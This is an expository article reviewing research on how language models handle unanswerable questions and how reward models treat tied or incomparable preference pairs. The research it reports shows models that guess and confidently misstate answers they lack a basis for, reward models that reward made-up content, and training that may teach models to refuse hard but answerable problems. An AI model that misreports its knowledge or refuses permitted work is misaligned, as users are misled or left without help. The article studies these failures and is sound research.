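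Baum and Lang's program also used binary search to look for crossings, but in a space with one dimension per pixel. In a plane, a program draws its boundary through two crossings. If each is off by up to $\rho$ and they are $D$ apart, the boundary can tilt by an angle whose tangent is $2\rho/D$. With $\rho=0.1$ and $D=0.2$, the angle is 45 degrees, enough to misclassify real digits far from any blur. A program can reduce the tilt by looking for crossings that are farther apart, or by asking a teacher who can say "I don't know" and keeping only the answers outside the blurred region.

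## Language models trained on questions that have no answer

A no-answer input is a question that nobody can answer. For example, if someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, nobody can work out the dose. A question about a person's birthday is not a no-answer input, even if a particular language model can't answer it because it has never read the date, since other people know the birthday.

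In training, a question that has a correct answer can look like one that doesn't. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only by memorizing it, as a network memorizes a random label. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 20% of the birthdays in a base model's training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model is one that has only learned to predict text.

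Most experiments use either questions about facts the model hasn't memorized or questions that leave out necessary information, and a result for one kind may not hold for the other. A model could learn the limits of its own memory and still fail to detect that a question leaves out a dog's weight when the answer depends on it.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model further on examples of the responses it should give. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when those responses contain facts the model doesn't know, using only questions that have answers.

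The researchers first had to find out which questions their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They asked it each question using ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the question as unknown. For example, the model placed a town called Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never in Hubbard County, the recorded answer. About 36% of the questions were unknown.

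They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown questions, always with the correct answers. It learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fit most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown questions from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 epochs the model had fit everything, and the unknown questions had clearly done harm. A simple formula describes the pattern:

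$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has fit, each as a share of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, fitting all of that half should cost about 4 points. The measured drop between the peak and the end of training was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Much of the damage was to facts the model had known. When the dataset contained only unknown questions, accuracy on the questions the model had originally known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that weren't in the dataset, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. In the small model of memorization described earlier, private weights stored the exceptions and left most other answers unchanged, but PaLM 2-S evidently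 did not keep the two as separate.

Every answer was correct, so none of this is label noise. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers it had no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work suggesting a more specific explanation, that learning new facts makes a model more likely to produce the newly learned answers even in unrelated contexts. Both explanations could be true.

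In a final test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The table shows their results for the half-unknown dataset, converted to shares of all test questions.

| Label on unknown training questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
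| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new label removed more than half of the wrong answers. It also lowered the share of correct answers by about 7 points at the early stopping point, so the model was declining some questions it would otherwise have got right. Long training did much less harm than before.

Although the study used only one model, now several generations old, it influenced practice. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

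### How a convention becomes a default

A model may be able to tell that a question is unfamiliar even if it has no idea of the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that such a model learns a single "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions. Suppose $n_y$ of the $n$ unfamiliar training examples have the answer $y$. If the model must use the same probabilities $P(y)$ for all of them, its loss is

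$$-\sum_y n_y \log P(y),$$

which is lowest when $P(y)=n_y/n$. The best blind guess therefore copies the proportions of the answers in the unfamiliar examples.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, again with questions that have answers. One test used multiple-choice exam questions and two training sets. In the first set, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached 25% for each letter, and those of the model trained on the second approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

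In another test, a model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions said it more often as the test questions became less familiar. A second model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. It said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. The difference between the models therefore came from which questions had the label.

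If a model does learn a blind guess, a convention for no-answer questions can become its default for hard questions that do have answers. Suppose a dataset contains 100 yes/no questions about people the model has never heard of. Sixty are about people who don't exist, and the builders labeled all of these "no". The other 40 are about real people, and half of their answers are "yes". The best blind guess is then "no" with a probability of

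$$\frac{60+20}{100}=80\%,$$

instead of 50% without the invented people. If the model always gives its likeliest answer, it will say "no" to every question about an obscure real person and get every "yes" wrong. This is spillover, and it can affect questions that are nothing like the invented ones except in being unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues didn't test questions that have no answer, so this is a prediction from their account. It assumes that the model treats these questions as unfamiliar in the same way as the questions they did test. The model may not do so for a question about the King of France, because "King of France" consists of very common words.

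The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four choices then has an expected reward of

$$0.25\times 2 - 0.75\times 3 = -1.75.$$

When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was better, and the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. It instead abstained more often on less familiar questions when there was no penalty for abstaining.

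Reward models, which score another model's responses during reinforcement learning, also had defaults. If the unfamiliar responses in a reward model's training data were all correct or all false, it came to score unfamiliar responses the same way. A reward model that scores unfamiliar responses as correct by default will reward another model for making things up. In later experiments on writing biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues found that scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low.

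### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, though it might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up information.

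They propose telling the model, as part of each question, to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. The penalty is 1 for $t=0.5$, 3 for $t=0.75$ and 9 for $t=0.9$. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of $1-t$, except that the model can read the threshold. With $t=0$ there is no penalty, and we are back to an ordinary accuracy score.

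The same formula covers questions that may have no answer. Suppose a model is 99% sure that a question has no answer, but thinks it would have an even chance of answering correctly if there is one. Then $p=0.01\times0.5=0.005$. Under an accuracy score, guessing earns an expected 0.005 points and abstaining earns zero, so the model should guess. With $t=0.5$, guessing earns an expected $-0.99$ points, so the model should abstain. An accuracy score therefore discourages a model from abstaining even when it has very strong evidence that a question has no answer.

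A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests the effect of scoring on four models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions that all have answers. To reduce errors, the model answers each question twice, checks whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. For GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also reduced correct ones from 49% to 42%. GPT-5 would therefore score lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its score rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

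When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, though not often enough. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Reinforcement learning and lost refusals

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, examined how this training affects models' responses to unanswerable questions. They took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, usually by removing a condition or making it vague.

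In one of these problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is $35\tfrac{7}{17}$. If the list starts with 1, the erased number must be 7. The edited problem doesn't say where the list starts, so the erased number could be 37, from the list 27 to 44, or 21, from the list 18 to 52. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

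Every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Ordinary training used only answerable problems and rewarded only correct solutions, so "I don't know" was never rewarded. After this training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often on all three tests. On a human-checked set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

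Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Each pair in the table shows the result of ordinary training first and the result of training on the mixture second. The last column shows average accuracy over five tests of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on answerable problems |
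|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Refusal rates recovered in the three larger models, and rose well above the original level in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but these models lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems, which brought its average refusal rate to about 90%. When the share was raised to 50%, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%, though it also had only half as many answerable problems to learn from.

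The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, are very different from the mathematics problems in training. Song and colleagues take the high refusal rates as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that refused all factual questions would have scored 100%. The answerable tests contain only mathematics, so they show that the models didn't start refusing every mathematics problem, but not whether the models would also refuse factual questions that have answers.

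The reward may also teach models to refuse hard problems that have answers. Let $v$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and $s$ the probability that the model solves it if it is answerable. Refusing earns $v$ on average and attempting a solution earns $(1-v)s$, so refusing is better when

$$v>(1-v)\,s.$$

Suppose one problem in ten is unanswerable and the model has no evidence about which ones, so that $v=0.1$. It should then refuse any problem it would solve less than one time in nine. Accuracy would barely fall, since the model would have got most of these problems wrong anyway. "I don't know" then becomes the response both to problems with missing information and to problems that are merely difficult, although a user could fix the first kind by supplying the information.

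The edited problems also contain some label noise. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's edits had failed. Some of the problems probably still had answers, and training rewarded the models for refusing to answer them.

### Reasoning training and missing context

*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Nobody can answer most of them as posed. An exception is the "stale" questions, whose answers changed after the model's training. The benchmark also includes mathematics and science problems from which the researchers removed everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on a sample.

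The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from to isolate the effect of reasoning training. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics, where reasoning training had improved their accuracy. When one of them was allowed to reason for up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 512, its accuracy rose further, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another.

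The researchers also followed the Tülu 3 family of models through its stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly increased appropriate abstention, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it for questions with missing context. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, reduced abstention, as we would expect if those rewards gave no credit for abstaining.

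The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often don't use it when answering. If so, part of the failure occurs at the final answer and may be easier to fix than an inability to recognize unanswerable questions. In *AbstentionBench*, instructions describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with few additional unnecessary abstentions.

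All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models abstain. Model size made almost no difference within the Llama family, which suggests that scale alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### Refusing claims that the evidence does not support

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) tested models' judgment of whether evidence supports a claim. A program can't check this judgment as it can check an answer in mathematics. A typical prompt contained a seriously flawed statistical claim, such as one based on a survey that many people hadn't answered, and an instruction to act on the analysis, but no question about whether the analysis was sound. Other prompts left out information that the task required.

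The title can mislead, because the question "Is this claim supported?" usually has a correct answer, which is "no" for the flawed claims. The evidence can't settle the question behind such a claim, such as whether one thing caused another, but a model that acts on the claim treats that question as answered.

Yin compared four models, which the study calls arms:

- an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B, that follows instructions
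- a general reasoning model of the same size, with no special training on flawed claims
- the ordinary model after supervised fine-tuning on 1,063 examples of good responses, followed by reinforcement learning in which another model judged the responses and penalized refusals of sound claims
- a placebo that went through the same process, except that Yin shuffled the example responses in the fine-tuning data so that they no longer matched the prompts

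The table also includes a version of the test that explicitly asked the models to evaluate each claim. AI raters judged the responses to flawed claims in two separate sessions, and the ranges show where the two sessions differed.

| Model | Refused flawed claims when told to act | Refused flawed claims when asked to evaluate | Refused sound claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 75–85% | 8.9% |
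| General reasoning | 10% | 60–75% | 28.5% |
| Trained on flawed claims | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Placebo | 5% | 7.5% | 91.1% |

The ordinary model could usually find the flaw when asked, but rarely mentioned it otherwise. Training closed that gap. The trained model wrongly refused only 3 of 281 sound claims, fewer than the ordinary model did. Including sound claims matters because a test with only unanswerable questions can't distinguish good judgment from blanket refusal.

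The placebo is nearly a pure case of the blind guess. When the responses no longer match the prompts, the best a model can do is learn which responses are common. If most of the example responses were refusals, the placebo would learn to refuse nearly everything, and it did refuse nearly all the sound claims. It still scored only 5% on the flawed claims, perhaps because its refusals described flaws in other claims. An automatic judge had marked 56% of the same responses correct.

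Each rate for flawed claims comes from only 40 responses, which are repeated attempts at eight task templates. A perfect score on 40 independent tasks has a standard 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100%, but if each template counts as one task, the lower end drops to about 68%. The training examples came from the same families of tasks as these templates, and only five of the 281 sound claims were clearly new to the model. An automatic judge produced the false-refusal rates, though AI raters rechecked 18 of the trained model's responses to sound claims and found at most one false refusal.

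The study also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model already refused all 40 flawed claims when told to act, which left no room for reinforcement learning to improve the result on this test. The result is mostly evidence of what well-matched examples can do.

### How often recent models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its questions all have answers, so it tests how models handle gaps in their knowledge, but not how they handle false premises or missing details. According to Artificial Analysis, the main score rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones but not refusals. A score of 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. This scoring amounts to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%.

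The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model that refuses every question has a rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful. On an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the same edition, at 67%, and a main score of 43, one point behind the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, guessing on roughly 73% of those it didn't get right. Its main score was still high because about three quarters of its answers were correct. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would have scored about $-5$, which is less than it would have scored by refusing every question.

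## Forced choices in human preference data

Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a poem or advice about a gift, has no answer that a program can check. Developers therefore show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Sometimes neither response is better, so the question has no correct answer, but annotators still have to choose a response if the form offers only two options.

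### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response gets a single number, its reward $r$, and the probability that an annotator chooses A over B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the model gives a 50% probability that an annotator will choose A. The probability is 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If annotators choose A in a share $p$ of many comparisons with B, the loss is lowest when $r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change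 these probabilities, so the model learns only how good the responses are relative to each other.

The formula has no outcome for a tie, so it can represent two equally good responses only by giving them the same reward. The reward model will learn to do this only if annotators choose each response about half the time. Annotators with no reason to prefer either response may not split that evenly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

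### Choosing the longer response when neither is better

Suppose that neither response is better in 30% of pairs, and that annotators always settle these pairs by choosing the longer one. In the other 70%, length has nothing to do with which response is better. The longer response then wins

$$0.3\times1+0.7\times0.5=65\%$$

of all comparisons. A reward model whose only feature is length, with a weight $w$ for being the longer response, learns

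$$w=\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35}\approx0.62.$$

When neither response is better and annotators tend to pick the longer one, the reward model learns a positive weight on length. A chatbot trained on that reward will learn to write longer responses to every kind of prompt, even though length never made a response better. If the annotators flipped coins instead, the longer response would win half the time and the weight would be zero.

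Adding quality as an input to the model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in the 70% of pairs with a better response, annotators choose it 90% of the time, and that the model has one weight for quality and one for length. The best weights are then about 2.86 for quality and 1.38 for length. Adding quality more than doubles the weight on length, because quality explains most of the choices in those pairs and only length can explain the choices in the other 30%.

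| Kind of pair | How often annotators choose the longer response | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 90% | 98.6% |
| Longer response is worse | 10% | 18.6% |
| Neither is better | 100% | 80% |

The model still ranks these pairs correctly. But if its reward is proportional to quality, it will prefer a longer, worse response whenever the difference in quality is less than about half that in the training pairs. With coin flips, the weights would be 2.20 for quality and 0 for length, so length would not affect the model's preference.

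For the threshold example, a more flexible class of functions removed the spillover. Here it may not, because the restriction comes from giving each response a single number. Call the responses good or bad, and long or short. Any reward function at all satisfies

$$\big[r_{\text{good, long}}-r_{\text{bad, short}}\big]-\big[r_{\text{good, short}}-r_{\text{bad, long}}\big]=\big[r_{\text{good, long}}-r_{\text{good, short}}\big]+\big[r_{\text{bad, long}}-r_{\text{bad, short}}\big].$$

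In the pairs with a better response, length makes no difference, so the left side should be zero. In the other pairs, the longer response is always chosen, so both terms on the right should be large. No reward function can satisfy both conditions. A flexible model can limit the error only if the prompt indicates which kind of pair it is, for example if neither response is ever better when someone asks for a poem.

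### Adding a tie to the formula

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry formula to ties long ago. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two of these extensions. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge may not perceive a small difference, so they added a threshold $\alpha$ that the perceived difference has to exceed before the judge names a winner. With $d=r_A-r_B$ and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$,

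$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\alpha=\ln3\approx1.10$, which Chen and colleagues use, two equal responses tie half the time. If the difference is 2, they tie about 25% of the time.

Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. If we again let equal responses tie half the time, it simplifies to

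$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(d/2)^2,\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2).$$

These are the probabilities we would get if two annotators voted independently under a Bradley–Terry model with half the reward difference, and we recorded a tie whenever they disagreed. A tie therefore has the same effect on training as one vote for each side. It pulls the two rewards together. Choosing a label by coin flip would do the same on average, but would add randomness.

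### The case for forcing a choice

A tie option can hide a real difference. If A is slightly better than B, with a reward difference of 0.2, annotators who must choose will pick A 55% of the time. After 1,000 forced choices, A's expected lead is about 100 votes, which is 3.2 times the standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. If annotators may declare a tie, and are so cautious that they do so 90% of the time, A's expected lead in the Rao–Kupper model is only about 19 votes, or 1.9 times the standard error. The forced choices include the faint preferences of many annotators who would otherwise have declared a tie.

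Whether forced choices are better depends on how often people use the tie button. With $\alpha=\ln3$, they declare a tie in about half of these comparisons, and A leads by about 75 votes, or 3.4 standard errors. This is slightly better than with forced choices because the remaining votes include fewer guesses. Under the Rao–Kupper model, forced choices are better for very small differences only if annotators would otherwise declare ties in more than about 62% of the pairs.

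All of this assumes that annotators who are forced to guess tend to pick the better response. When neither response is better, their guesses tend to follow some other feature, such as length. If the longer response wins 65% of the time, annotators may slightly prefer length in every pair, or they may use it only to decide the 30% of pairs in which neither response is better. The votes alone can't distinguish these explanations.

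### Training on tied pairs

Many developers avoid the problem by discarding close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs with similar responses, and tested what difference this makes. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model's own probabilities define the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

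$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

In one experiment, a language model produced 32 translations of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the higher-scoring one still counted as the winner. There were about 16,000 pairs of each kind. The table shows results on new sentences with $\beta=0.1$. The margin is the difference in reward between the winner and the loser. The last two columns show how often the Rao–Kupper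 rule correctly classified pairs as clear or tied from these margins.

| Training | Margin on clear pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Margin on tied pairs | Clear pairs recognized | Tied pairs recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, tied pairs added with a winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper version, tied pairs marked as ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |

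As with the hospital patients, leaving tied pairs out of training didn't make the model neutral about them. On most tied pairs, it gave one translation a probability of winning close to 100%. Its average margin on these pairs was near zero only because strong preferences in both directions canceled out.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. It also kept the model closer to its starting point, as the formula predicts, because if each response in a pair should win half the time, the best solution leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Experiments on French translation and on summarizing posts had similar results. When Chen and colleagues marked the tied pairs as ties and used either of the two extended formulas, the models performed about as well as with clear pairs alone while staying closer to the starting point. These ties came from automatic scores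 rather than from annotators who couldn't choose, so they are good examples of nearly equal responses but not of pairs that have no winner for other reasons.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) reports the same pattern in reward models for generated video. A standard Bradley–Terry model often gave the two videos in a tied pair substantially different rewards. Training with a loss that includes ties as a possible outcome brought those differences close to zero.

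### Equal and incomparable responses

Two responses can fail to have a winner without being equal. Philosophers test for this with the small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Chang gives the example of choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. If neither is better, an extra $1,000 a year improves the law career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophy career. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz used a lawyer and a clarinettist to make the same point. Similarly, correcting a typo improves a rhyming poem, but someone who couldn't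 choose between that poem and one in free verse will probably still be unable to.

Here I call such responses incomparable, as Raz does. Chang thinks they can still be comparable through a fourth relation called parity, but this disagreement doesn't affect the argument about rewards.

No single number per response can represent this pattern if we read "no winner" as equality. The comparisons of B with A and with A+ would require

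$$r_A=r_B\quad\text{and}\quad r_{A+}=r_B,$$

so A and A+ would have the same reward, although A+ is better. A Bradley–Terry model has to compromise. Suppose that annotators choose A+ over A 90% of the time, and split evenly between B and each of the other two. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting rewards predict that A+ beats A only 76% of the time, that A+ beats B 64% of the time, and that A beats B only 36% of the time. The comparison of A+ with A has a correct answer, and the model has become less sure of it because of two comparisons that don't.

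A tie threshold helps only a little. If a response has to lead by more than $\alpha$ to win, B can tie with both A and A+ by scoring between them, within $\alpha$ of each, while A+ still beats A. But if another correction turns A+ into A++, which clearly beats A+, then A++ is more than $2\alpha$ above A, and B cannot be within $\alpha$ of both A and A++. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that statisticians developed tie models for contests in which ties are a minority of outcomes and occur between nearly equal players. In the paper's own data, most comparisons have no winner, which can mean that a difference didn't stand out rather than that the two items are similar.

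We could also give each response a range of rewards and say that one response beats another only if its whole range is higher. This handles A, A+ and A++, because B can have a wide range that overlaps all three. It fails if B also has a slightly improved version, B+, which beats B but not A. Then

$$\text{low}_{A+}\le\text{high}_B<\text{low}_{B+}\le\text{high}_A<\text{low}_{A+},$$

which is impossible. Chang gives a proof in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges cannot represent parity.

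One objection to the existence of incomparability is that one option is really better and we just don't know which. Chang replies that you may find that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of jasmine tea tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. John Broome and others argue that "better than" is vague, so it is indeterminate which option is better. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) proves that a set of principles about value rules out incomparability in how good things are for a person. Whichever view is right, annotators who judge the poems as described will produce choices that no set of rewards can fit. If there is a correct answer to whether A or B is better, they could give it only by luck.

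*The Specification Trap* (2025) uses Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure to argue that no utility function can represent human values completely, and that a system which has to act must weigh the values against each other, break ties arbitrarily or ask a person every time. An arbitrary tie-break seems harmless when a chatbot only needs to produce one of two good poems, but it does harm when a dataset records the choice as evidence that one poem was better, because the reward model then judges other poems by whatever supposedly made that one better.

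### When annotators prefer different responses

A pair can also lack a winner because different people prefer different responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement between annotators in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each compared by four annotators who could declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, for which three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

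Few of these disagreements look like mistakes. In a sample that the researchers sorted by hand, response length was a cause of 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word response was better than a 53-word one. About a fifth of the disagreements involved prompts that people could reasonably interpret in different ways. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, since annotators may miss an error or disagree about how much it matters.

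In all these cases, there is a correct answer to which response a particular annotator prefers, but there may not be one to which response is better. The usual practice is still to take a majority vote and record one winner. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on such labels and measured the difference between the scores the models gave the two responses. For a model trained to predict the average HelpSteer2 score, the difference was 1.57 points when the annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When each response had an annotator who significantly preferred it, the difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the one for ties.

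Training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority vote made the predictions less extreme, but the predictions still didn't distinguish pairs that divided annotators from other pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a small reward gap identified pairs with significant disagreement. The AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49 for the Bradley–Terry models, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

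A single score for each response can't show whether annotators are indifferent or divided. Responses A and B get the same average score if every annotator gives both a 3, but also if half the annotators give A a 5 and B a 1 and the other half do the reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. In the first case both variances are 0, and in the second both are 4. On MultiPref, this model chose the preferred response about as accurately as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%), and its AUC for detecting disagreement was 0.615 instead of 0.458. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached an AUC of 0.648. That is better than chance, but a developer who used it to remove divisive pairs would still miss many and remove many others by mistake.

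*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case of a model that gives each response a distribution of rewards. Such a model can represent the small-improvement pattern if it accounts for people judging similar responses by similar standards. Suppose that annotators' scores for A, A+ and B all have a standard deviation of 1, and that A+ has a mean only 0.1 higher than the other two. If the scores for A and A+ have a correlation of 0.999, and those for B are independent of both, then A+ beats A in about 99% of comparisons but beats B in only 53%. Zhang and colleagues estimate a correlation from how many annotators declared a tie and include it when they train their model, but they leave it out when they use the model to compare responses.

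The same problem affects evaluation. Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare other models' responses. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judging prompt on MultiPref. The judge named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge preferred the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users think it should will therefore get a lower score, even though the annotators were divided on whether refusing was worse.

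### When several ratings are reasonable

Even a single annotator may think more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. For example, an annotator who is asked whether a comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" defensible, because the context is missing or the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely. A forced choice records only one of these answers. Researchers can instead ask for a response set, which contains every answer the annotator considers reasonable.

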